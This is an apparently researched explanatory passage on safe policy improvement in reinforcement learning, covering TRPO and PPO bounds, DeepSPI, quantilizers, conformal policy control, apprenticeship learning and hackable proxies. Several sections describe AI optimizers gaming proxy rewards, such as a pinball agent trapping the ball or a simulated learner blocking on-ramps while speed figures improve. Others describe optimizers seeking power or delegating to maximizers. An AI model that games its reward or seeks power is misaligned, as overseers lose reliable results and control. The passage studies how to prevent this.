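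The gain grows in proportion to α, but the penalty grows with its square. A choice by π′ gives a misleading result only if an earlier choice by π′ has led to an unusual state, and when α is small, the chance that π′ makes both choices is roughly proportional to α². So if Ā is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement.

In the commuter's case Ā is 0.89, ε is 10 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 8.9α − 1,800α².

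| α | Gain (minutes) | Penalty (minutes) | Guaranteed change (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0089 | 0.0018 | +0.0071 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0223 | 0.0113 | +0.0110 |
| 0.005 | 0.0445 | 0.0450 | −0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0890 | 0.1800 | −0.0910 |

The best α is (1 − γ)Ā / 4γε, or about 0.0025. The commuter would follow the new policy about once in 400 decisions, for a guaranteed gain of two thirds of a second. She can then estimate the advantages again and take another step.

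The full algorithm also allows for errors in estimating Ā, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves the policy. It stops when it can no longer find a policy with a large enough average advantage. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, it stops within 7,200 updates, regardless of the number of states. But with four actions and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 1.4 million trajectories to check each update.

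Kakade and Langford assume that the learner can restart from a wide spread of states, because otherwise it might never reach the important ones. In one of their examples, a corridor with 50 states where most moves lead away from the goal, an agent acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. The guarantee covers the average return from these restart states, and the return from the real starting state can fall while that average improves. They say that, in general, no update rule can be guaranteed to improve both.

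### Trust regions

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, since the learner has to keep every policy it has mixed in. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extend the bound to any new policy by replacing α with a distance between the two policies. For one state, the distance is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others, and the bound uses the largest such share, D, over all states:

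J(π′) ≥ J(π) + estimated gain − 4εγ / (1 − γ)² × D²

The estimated gain is the advantage of π′, averaged over the states the old policy visits and divided by 1 − γ, and ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action. D² is at most the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, so that maximum can replace it. A learner that maximizes the right-hand side can't do worse than before, because keeping the old policy makes both the gain and the penalty zero.

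At γ = 0.99 the penalty coefficient is 39,600 times the largest advantage. The estimated gain can't exceed 2εD/(1 − γ), so it can outweigh the penalty only if D is below (1 − γ)/2γ, about half a percentage point. Under the guarantee, the learner can move at most that much probability in any state, however good an alternative looks. SPIBB moved 60 percentage points from the motorway to the ring road in a single update. The same change would take at least about 120 updates here, each with new data.

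Schulman and colleagues say that steps of the size the theory recommends would be very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore replaces the penalty with a user-tuned limit on the KL divergence. Limiting the divergence in every state would be impractical, so TRPO limits its average over the states that the old policy visits. TRPO also estimates advantages from samples, whereas the theorem assumes they are exact. With these changes, the theorem no longer covers the algorithm. TRPO still learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and to play Atari games from the screen image, and its return tended to rise steadily.

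Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, partly close this gap with a bound that uses the average distance over the old policy's states:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ estimated gain − 2γε / (1 − γ)² × average distance

Here ε is again the largest average advantage of the new policy's choices in any state. The average distance is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence, so TRPO's kind of limit does imply a guarantee. If the average KL divergence is at most δ (a distance here, unlike the δ that stands for a probability of failure), one update can lower the return by no more than

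√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had given the same formula for TRPO a year earlier.

This justifies averaging over states, but the bound is still useless at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.04, it permits a loss of 2,800ε. Even without a KL limit, the performance difference lemma shows that no policy can lose more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε. The bound improves on that only if the KL limit is below about 0.00005. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the best limits at γ = 0.99 were between 0.04 and 0.13, roughly 800 to 2,500 times larger.

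Achiam and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety constraints, such as a limit on how often a robot enters a dangerous area. A similar formula, with the constraint's advantages in place of the reward's, bounds how far each update can exceed the limit. Its factor of 1/(1 − γ)² makes this guarantee just as loose.

### What the practical methods do

An algorithm can be safe even if its bound is loose, and it may work for the reasons given in the theory even when the constants make the bound useless in practice. Two studies by overlapping groups at MIT tested this possibility on simulated walking robots.

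The more recent study, by Engstrom and colleagues, compares TRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), its simpler successor from 2017. PPO clips the likelihood ratio between the new and old policies, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, instead of explicitly limiting the distance between them. The learner gains nothing by raising a good action's probability past the upper limit. TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its limit, as its design practically ensures, and well-tuned PPO also kept it small. But PPO's likelihood ratios repeatedly went outside the clipping range. The ratios all equal 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step, which can overshoot. Once a ratio is outside the range, clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't pull the policy back.

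PPO's standard code also contains several adjustments that its paper barely mentions, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The study trained at least 80 agents for each score to separate the effects of these adjustments.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with adjustments | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without adjustments | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
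| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping, adjustments tuned separately | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The adjustments generally mattered more than the choice between TRPO and PPO. Removing the clipping lowered the final score by 13 percent on the walker and 6 percent on the hopper, and raised it slightly on the humanoid. Final scores don't show how many updates made a policy worse during training. They also don't show that keeping each new policy close to the last is unnecessary, since the well-tuned versions whose steps the study measured did keep the average KL divergence small. The results do suggest that PPO's updates stay small largely because of details like the learning rate, which are not part of any improvement theorem.

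The earlier study, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), is more damaging because it concerns the advantages. The algorithms usually estimate the direction of each update from about 2,000 recorded decisions. When the researchers compared these estimates with one based on 10 million decisions, the match was poor and got worse during training. The correlation was sometimes zero or negative. On the walker, the network that estimates V was off by about 50 percent.

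They then measured the return along the direction of each update. Early in training, steps that raised the estimated gain also raised the return, but later such steps often lowered it. Using far more data largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO. The agents still improved over the whole of training, so an agent can end up performing well despite occasional bad updates. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but the guarantee was meant to ensure that no single update made the policy worse.

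*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that conservative policy iteration and its extension, safe policy iteration, still lack versions that keep their per-step guarantee when a neural network or other approximation estimates the values.

### Learned world models

In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) try to provide such guarantees for a learner that also trains a world model, a neural network that predicts rewards and next states. The network uses a compressed representation of each state, so it can handle raw images.

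Large policy changes can go wrong in two ways here. First, the model may be badly mistaken about places that the current policy rarely visits. If it predicts a reward of 20 where the real rewards are negative, the policy that is optimal under the model will go there. Second, the representation may merge states that differ only under actions the current policy seldom takes. Suppose an untried action earns 2 in one state and −20 in another, and the agent is in the first state nine times out of ten. If the representation merges the two states, the agent may see the action succeed a few times and adopt it in both, earning −0.2 on average.

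Delgrange and colleagues therefore require every action's likelihood ratio to stay between 2 − C and C, with C below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, no action's probability can change by more than about 1 percent of its present value. They prove that the true gain is then at least the gain that the world model predicts, minus an error term:

error = average episode length × (reward error/γ + K × transition error) × ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

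D is now the largest likelihood ratio, and K measures how sharply values can differ between neighbouring states in the representation. The two model errors are averages over the current policy's own data, so the learner can measure them without knowing anything about states it hasn't visited. This improves on bounds that require the model to be accurate everywhere. The theorem also requires that the model's predictions not change too abruptly between similar states, and that the representation stay fixed during the update.

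The multipliers are again very large. With γ = 0.99, D = 1.005 and episodes of 1,000 steps, an average reward error of 0.001 adds about 300 to the error term, but two policies' returns can differ by at most 200 if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, replaces the strict limit with PPO's clipping. It subtracts the model's errors from the advantage before clipping, so that clipping also discourages large policy changes caused by improving the representation. Clipping doesn't prevent large changes, however, so DeepSPI doesn't enforce the condition its theorem requires.

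In a small maze built to cause the merging problem, PPO merged the two critical cells and reached a return of only about 4.8. DeepSPI kept them apart and reached about 8. The larger test used 57 Atari games with added randomness, including a 30 percent chance that the game repeats the previous action. Over eight runs per game, DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO and DeepMDP, which trains a similar model without limiting its effect on the policy. DeepSPI also predicted transitions more accurately than DeepMDP, though not rewards. DeepSPI took about an hour per run, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

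These results are good evidence that training a world model this way helps an agent learn, but much weaker evidence of safe improvement, because a higher score doesn't show that fewer updates did harm. A variant called DreamSPI, which improves its policy entirely on trajectories generated by the world model, tests the theorem more directly. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was below those of PPO and DeepMDP. Delgrange and colleagues attribute the lower score to the method's need for fresh data from the current policy.

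### A trusted reward

More data and better models can make the advantages more accurate, but all of these methods calculate advantages from the reward they receive. If that reward is a proxy, the theorems apply only to the proxy, as with the earlier guarantees. These methods also limit each update only relative to the previous policy, so small changes can eventually add up to a large departure from the original baseline. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, common in language-model training, is one way to resist this.

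Gradual change does have a practical benefit. If a learner in the traffic simulator learned to block the on-ramps gradually, over many updates, people would have time to notice the queues and stop the training. But they would need to watch the ramps to notice, since the speed figures would look better every week.

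## Sampling from the best of the baseline's actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she proposed in a 2016 paper, limits the total departure from a fixed baseline instead of the size of each step. SPIBB lets the new policy freely change how often it takes well-recorded actions. The quantilizer limits those changes too, because it addresses doubt about the goal.

A quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, suggests a baseline that gives each action the probability that a person would take it. In the summary's example of what can go wrong without such a limit, a program maximizes its stock market winnings and causes a crash, because nothing in its goal penalizes crashes.

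### The algorithm

Suppose a firm knows how often its human traders take each of four actions. The proxy is profit, in thousands of dollars. Cornering the market (buying up most of the supply of something) is the most profitable action but can cause a crash.

| Action | Profit | Baseline probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner the market | 50 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
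| Well-researched trade | 5 | 0.069 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Routine trade | 2 | 0.330 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hold | 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average profit** | | 1.06 | 4.55 | 9.50 |

For q = 0.1, the quantilizer takes three steps:

1. Rank the actions by the proxy.
2. Starting with the best, add up the baseline probabilities until they reach 0.1. The top two actions make 0.07, so the routine trade contributes only 0.03 of its 0.33.
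3. Divide these amounts by 0.1, so that they add up to 1, and sample an action.

With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the baseline. As q approaches 0, it turns into a maximizer that always takes the best action the baseline ever takes. In this example, it becomes a maximizer at q = 0.001 and corners the market every time.

### The cost bound

Let D(a) be the baseline's probability for action *a* and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Because Q(a) is at most D(a) divided by q, no likelihood ratio exceeds 1/q. Now let c(a) be any harm that the proxy leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up the actions gives

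Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's. If a crash has a cost of 1, and only cornering the market causes a crash, the baseline's expected cost is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the bound is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The quantilizer reaches this bound because it corners the market one time in ten. A maximizer's expected cost would be 1.

The firm doesn't have to measure the harm or even think of it, whereas the user of a Seldonian algorithm has to write down each kind of harm in advance. But the bound is a multiple of the baseline's expected harm, so it's reassuring only if that harm is very small.

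### Why no other policy earns more within the budget

Taylor also proves that the q-quantilizer earns the most proxy reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's for every cost function.

To see why, imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses which actions are harmful, limited only by a cap on the baseline's expected cost. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the cost on the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor. Expected cost then rises by the same factor, so a policy that stays within the budget against every adversary can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q. The policy that earns the most proxy reward under this restriction is a quantilizer, which raises the best action's probability to its limit, then the next best's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

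Mixing a little of a new policy into the baseline, as Kakade and Langford do, gains less than quantilizing under the same limit on how much an action's probability can rise. If the firm corners the market 1 percent of the time and otherwise follows the baseline, the probability of cornering the market rises about elevenfold and the average profit is 1.54. A quantilizer with the same limit averages 4.80.

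The theorem assumes that nobody knows where the harm is. If the firm suspects that extremely high profits usually come with hidden damage, it should also cut off the top of the ranking. It could then make only well-researched trades, which earn 5 on average and never corner the market.

### When imitation or full optimization does better

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into the proxy and a hidden part, and assumes the hidden part lowers the baseline's average reward by at most *k*. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus *k*/*q*.

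Suppose the traders' actions do at most $200 of hidden harm on average, so *k* is 0.2. Imitating them guarantees about 0.86, q = 0.1 guarantees 2.55, and q = 0.01 guarantees −10.5. The best choice is q = 0.07, which guarantees 2.79. But if the firm estimates *k* at 0.02, the best choice appears to be q = 0.001, which always corners the market. Nobody can measure *k*, and underestimating it by a factor of ten is enough to turn a cautious policy into a maximizer.

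Carey then allows the hidden part to be positive, up to some limit *c*. Gains from some actions can then mask losses from others in the baseline's average, which lowers the guarantee by a further (1 − q)c/q, or 4.5 for q = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5. Quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, though the best q may be 1, which means imitating the baseline.

If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, no policy can guarantee more than the better of imitation and full optimization. If no action has a hidden loss of more than 30, cornering the market guarantees 20, far more than imitation does. If the limit is 60, the guarantee for cornering the market falls to −10, so the firm should imitate its traders.

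If losses and gains are both unbounded, only imitating the baseline gives any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than the baseline does and another less often. An adversary can assign an enormous loss to the first action and an offsetting gain to the second without changing the baseline's average.

Which case applies depends on the task. If a designer wants a high pinball score without a particular trick, the hidden part is a penalty for the trick and can't be positive. It's much harder to set a limit for actions with large, unpredictable consequences. Suppose each trade eventually does either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, with equal probability. The baseline's average is then 0, but its expected cost, counting only the harm, is 500. With q = 0.1, the bound is 5,000. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high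 or very low expected utility, which is a good reason to use them only for narrow tasks.

### Choosing the fraction

A quantilizer can also fail because q is badly chosen. If q is too large, the quantilizer mostly takes mediocre actions, and if q is too small, all the actions it might take could be harmful. Sometimes no value of q works, because the only way to score well on the proxy is to do harm, and then the proxy needs to be replaced.

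Capping the reward a task can earn makes the choice easier. If the firm counts any profit above 5 as 5, cornering the market scores no higher than a well-researched trade. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer that splits ties in the baseline's proportions then corners the market 1.4 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. This works because a common, harmless action also earns the maximum.

How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. A simple approximation is to draw many actions from a model that imitates people and pick one at random from the best fraction q. But if q is one in a million, that takes at least a million draws per decision.

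### Is a quantilizer just a restricted optimizer?

One objection is that a quantilizer amounts to an optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. In a long list of actions drawn at random from the baseline, about one in every 1/q is in the top fraction q. An optimizer that can only output a position on the list therefore needs about log₂(1/q) bits to do as well as the quantilizer, or about 7 bits at q = 0.01.

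The comparison also works in reverse if the baseline generates strategies as random strings of bits. A strategy that takes *n* bits to describe then has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as the best such strategy. Critics conclude that a quantilizer is no safer than a powerful optimizer with a narrow output channel, which they don't consider safe because a short message might be enough to start a dangerous program.

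The equivalence is roughly right, but how much a few bits of optimization can achieve depends on the baseline. Suppose people steer a robot with a joystick to make coffee, and succeed about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 is like an optimizer that uses two bits to choose one of four human attempts. If the baseline were random motor commands, the robot would almost always just twitch, so q would have to be tiny to get any coffee, and the cost bound would be too loose to be useful. The objection therefore holds for random baselines, and for very small values of q with any baseline.

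A similar reply applies to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which shows that maximizers aren't the only decision-makers that tend to keep their options open. In its Pac-Man example, a game ends with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. For every assignment of values that makes the ghost the best ending, swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's gives two more that make a fruit the best, so staying alive is best under most assignments. The paper's results extend to quantilizers, but with a baseline that makes every outcome equally likely. If the baseline instead imitates people, and people would seize control of some resource one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000.

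The same limit applies if the quantilizer could hand its task to a maximizer. An agent that only wants a good enough result might do this, because maximizing is an effective way to get one. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid it if such delegation is sufficiently unusual under the baseline. Inventing thousands of slight variations on a dangerous action doesn't get around the limit, because the limit depends on the baseline's total probability for all of them.

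### Experiments on gaming the proxy

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differs from the true reward. Each quantilizer was a neural network that imitated the top fraction of human recordings, ranked by the proxy. The experiments treated a whole policy as a single action instead of quantilizing each step separately. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decision processes with many steps.

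| Task | Recordings | Proxy | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 901 | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The true reward was the usual score for the first two tasks. For pinball it was the score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent between the bumpers. Carey compared quantilizers with q between 0.01 and 0.5, over five runs each, to plain imitation and to an ordinary reinforcement learner that optimized the proxy.

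On all three tasks, the optimizers got high proxy rewards but low true rewards, and the quantilizers beat them. On the hopping robot, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger fractions did not. On the mountain car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the theory gives quantilizers a guarantee, because the hidden part is never positive in that task. The disappointing result may be due to a shortage of examples, since the top 1 percent of the recordings contains only 4 games of pinball, compared with about 38 attempts with the hopping robot. Another possible reason is that the guarantee applies to sampling from the exact distribution, not from a neural network's imitation of it. The experiments therefore support staying close to human behaviour, but only the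 hopping robot results give much support for adding the proxy.

### Setting the cap from the baseline's records

If people can observe the harm that the baseline does, they can use those records to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy, whose average harm they assume is within the user's limit, α. They combine it with an optimized policy, which can come from any training method, in four steps:

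1. Run the safe policy and record the harm that each action does.
2. For a trial value β, give each action either its optimized probability or β times its safe probability, whichever is smaller. Rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Estimate the resulting policy's average harm by weighting the safe policy's records with likelihood ratios. Include one imaginary record with the worst possible harm.
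4. Start with a small β, which gives almost exactly the safe policy, and increase it until the estimated harm exceeds α. Deploy the policy for the last β that passed.

Suppose a laboratory's safe policy proposes familiar molecules 90 percent of the time and novel ones 10 percent. Chemists can't make 2 percent of the familiar molecules or 30 percent of the novel ones, so the policy's failure rate is 4.8 percent. An optimized policy proposes novel molecules 80 percent of the time and fails 24.4 percent of the time. With α at 10 percent and plenty of records, the method stops at about β = 0.8. Step 2 then gives familiar molecules 0.2 and novel ones 0.08, which rescale to about 71 and 29 percent. Novel molecules are now 2.9 times as common as under the safe policy. (The rescaling is why this ratio is larger than β.)

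The imaginary record adds a margin for error. With 99 equally weighted records, each a success or a failure, at most nine can be failures, because the imaginary record counts as a tenth failure out of 100. Some margin is necessary because choosing the boldest policy that looks safe favours policies that, by chance, look less harmful in the records than they are.

The theorem guarantees that

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

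where B is the largest possible harm and ε is the average proportional change in β when one record is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. The guarantee covers average harm, so it may not hold for a particular patient or prompt. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, and that the method uses exact weights. These take too long to calculate, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations in practice.

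They report results on three tasks. The first tests a more general version of the calibration, not the cap on likelihood ratios. This version sets a confidence threshold for removing doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. The share of remaining claims that were false stayed within the target at every level tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

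In the second task, a learner chose which examples to add to its training data, from datasets on robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. An artificial constraint put some examples off limits. With α at 0.2, the method kept violations at the target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap.

In the third, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of molecular design. Without the cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap limited that share, and values of α above 0.6 gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. But a limit that allows 60 percent of proposals to fail mainly saves effort. Such a loose limit is acceptable here because an infeasible sequence wastes a test without harming anyone.

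Conformal policy control can calibrate its cap only if someone records the harm. If the engineers using the traffic simulator recorded only average speed, they could not calibrate a limit on blocked on-ramps. A quantilizer that sampled whole drives would still block the ramps at most 1/q times as often as ordinary drivers do, but the engineers would have to choose q without knowing how often ordinary drivers block them.

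## How many competing goals leave room for any improvement

A quantilizer is allowed to do worse than its baseline, as long as its expected harm stays within a fixed multiple of the baseline's. A stricter requirement is that a policy do no worse than the baseline under any goal that might be the true one. Action A in the four-option table near the start met this requirement because it gained under all three rewards. But each further reward adds a condition, and with enough conflicting rewards, the baseline may be the only policy that meets them all. In that case, an agent that would have done nothing under maximin could only keep imitating the baseline.

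### A fourth reward

Suppose the machine's owners can't rule out a fourth reward, R4, under which switching off is worth 0, the baseline 3, action A 2 and action C 4. The options then have these gains over the baseline:

| Option | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R2 and R4 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | −5 | −4 | 6 | −3 | −7 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action A | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
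| Action C | 7 | −7 | −14 | 1 | −6 |

Every option except the baseline now does worse than the baseline under at least one reward, and mixing options doesn't help. A mixture's gain is the weighted average of its options' gains. If a mixture is no worse than the baseline under both R2 and R4, its gains under those two rewards must add up to at least 0. Including any share of switching off or of C makes that total negative. This leaves mixtures of A and the baseline, but any share of A makes the mixture worse than the baseline under R4. R2 and R4 are therefore enough to rule out everything except the baseline.

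Maximin still switches the machine off. The anchored planner keeps it running but, as with Bewley's inertia, never changes what it does while R2 and R4 both remain possible. The owners can avoid this by relaxing the test. They can choose A if they accept a loss of up to 1. They could also assign probabilities, in which case A has a positive expected gain whenever R4's probability is below one half.

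### When a change is an improvement under every reward

Because returns are sums of occupancy times reward, a policy's gain over the baseline depends only on the change in occupancy, *d*:

J(π, R) − J(π_B, R) = Σ d(s, a) × R(s, a)

The new policy does at least as well as the baseline under every reward in a set exactly when this sum is at least 0 for each reward. Suppose a commuter moves 10 percent of her time from side streets to the motorway. Under a reward that values the motorway at 3 and the side streets at 1, she gains 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. Under a reward that values them at 1 and 2, the same change loses 0.1, so it fails the test if she can't rule out that reward.

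If *d* and R are drawn as arrows, the sum is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and negative beyond that. If the set contains a reward and its negative, any change that gains under one loses under the other, so only changes that affect neither are allowed. A commuter who doesn't know whether motorway driving is good or bad has to keep her motorway time the same, although she can still swap one side street for another. If the rewards point in every direction, any change loses under at least one of them, so she has to divide her time exactly as the baseline does.

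The number of rewards matters less than whether they oppose each other. No change to the baseline can improve two exactly opposite rewards at once. With more rewards, the room for improvement depends on how many directions the learner can move in. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the possible occupancy measures form a polytope with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which is 75 for 25 states and 4 actions. If the baseline gives every action some probability in every state, the learner can move a little way in any direction within the polytope. Even 75 rewards can then all be improved at once, provided that none is a linear combination of the others (counting only differences that some policy can affect).

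Two nearly opposite rewards leave very little room to improve both. If they are 170 degrees apart, the best compromise direction is 85 degrees from each. A step in that direction improves each reward by only about 9 percent as much as a step of the same size straight along that reward.

### Imitating a bad driver or improving on one

Two methods for learning from an expert show how much difference a little knowledge of the goal can make. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit another. The weights are unknown and can be positive or negative, but their sizes add up to at most 1. Let F(π) list the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy. Then for any weights *w*,

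| w · F(π) − w · F(expert) | ≤ distance between F(π) and F(expert)

So if the learner's totals are within ε of the expert's, its return is also within ε of the expert's, whatever the weights. The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert most outperforms all the policies it has so far, trains the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the expert's lead is at most ε. It can then mix these policies to match the expert's totals.

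Matching feature totals is less strict than copying every action. On one grid of 16,384 states, Abbeel and Ng used 64 features, so the learner had to match only 64 totals, while its occupancy measure could vary in 49,152 dimensions. But the learner can't use the remaining freedom to improve, because changes that preserve those totals leave its return the same under every admitted reward.

The guarantee also holds equally for a very bad expert. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated several styles for two minutes each, including a "nice" style that avoided other cars and a "nasty" one that hit as many as possible. The algorithm imitated both. The nasty demonstration scored 0.117 on the collision feature, and the algorithm's imitation scored 0.133.

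Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. They write every feature so that more of it is better, which makes all the weights non-negative, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The learner then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the expert:

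v* = max_π min_w [ w · F(π) − w · F(expert) ]

The worst weights put all the weight on the feature that improves least, so v* is positive only if the learner can improve every feature at once. The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then gives more weight to the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. The final policy is to choose one of these policies at random and follow it throughout. With enough demonstrations and repetitions, its return is at least the expert's plus v* − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

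Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner that matches the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner that knows the signs | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
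| Learner that matches the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learner that knows the signs | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Learner that knows the signs, with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

With the bad expert, the learner that knows the signs improves all three features, so it beats the expert under every admitted reward. The fast expert already drives at top speed, and speed might be all that matters, so v* is 0. The learner still halves the collisions, so it is better than the fast expert under any reward that gives collisions some weight.

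The last row uses no baseline, so it is ordinary maximin. Its result equals the result with the bad expert, so in that case the result came from knowing the signs, not from comparing with the baseline. Comparing with the fast expert was harmful if safety matters, because the learner had to maintain the expert's speed and it still hit a car every two seconds.

When a designer isn't sure about a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, v* becomes 0 and the algorithm imitates the expert, as Abbeel and Ng's does.

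Methods that use probabilities fall between these two. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that a learner minimizing its regret against a demonstrator will imitate the demonstrator where it is very unsure of a feature's weight, but can do better where it is confident of the weight's sign. A pure worst-case method can't make this distinction. On the grid of red and white cells, Brown and colleagues also tested an older maximin method that penalizes the largest deviation from the demonstrated totals. It avoided red cells, but matching the totals so closely made it move partly at random, and it didn't always reach the exit quickly.

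### Why almost no proxy is safe to optimize freely

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a learner can avoid lowering the true reward however it optimizes a proxy. They call the proxy and the true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. This test is much stricter than checking whether the optimized policy does worse than the baseline.

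They prove that when a learner can choose any stochastic policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same. This is because, if the arrows for the two rewards point in different directions, some step is at less than 90 degrees to the proxy's arrow and more than 90 degrees to the true reward's. A learner that can move a little way in any direction can take that step, which raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

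Restricting the policies can change this. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a worse plan never scores higher on the proxy than a better one. But if it can also decide by tossing a coin, cleaning only the attic on half of all days (true value 0.5) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen every day (true value 1).

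For finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. They construct one by rotating the true reward vector until two policies that it ranked differently are tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem left out, which is that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either correctly or in reverse. Even with this correction, the theorem isn't much help in practice, because this construction requires knowing the true reward.

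Unhackable proxies remain impossible even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because these sets still allow small steps in every direction. The same is true of the set of policies close to a baseline that takes every action with some probability. Staying near such a baseline does, however, limit how much harm a wrong step can do.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for a planner that knows the reward but has an imperfect model of the environment. If the planner can choose among all policies, the model will rank some pair in the wrong order unless it ranks them all correctly or gives them all the same value. For models, even limiting the choice to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a useful exception.

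Safe improvement is still possible. R1 and R2 are hackable because moving from the baseline to C gains under one and loses under the other, but A beats the baseline under both. Safe improvement requires only one harmless step from the baseline, whereas unhackability requires every step that the proxy favours to be harmless from every starting point. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues also consider it too restrictive and instead assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the baseline's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes their definition of reward hacking as less strict.

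### How much uncertainty is too much

A planner who thinks the proxy is roughly right could admit every reward within some angle θ of it. If a step from the baseline is at an angle α to the proxy, it may be at an angle of up to α + θ to the true reward. The step is therefore safe under all the admitted rewards exactly when α + θ is at most 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues express this as a test that a learner can calculate:

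proxy gain / size of the change in occupancy ≥ sin θ × size of the proxy

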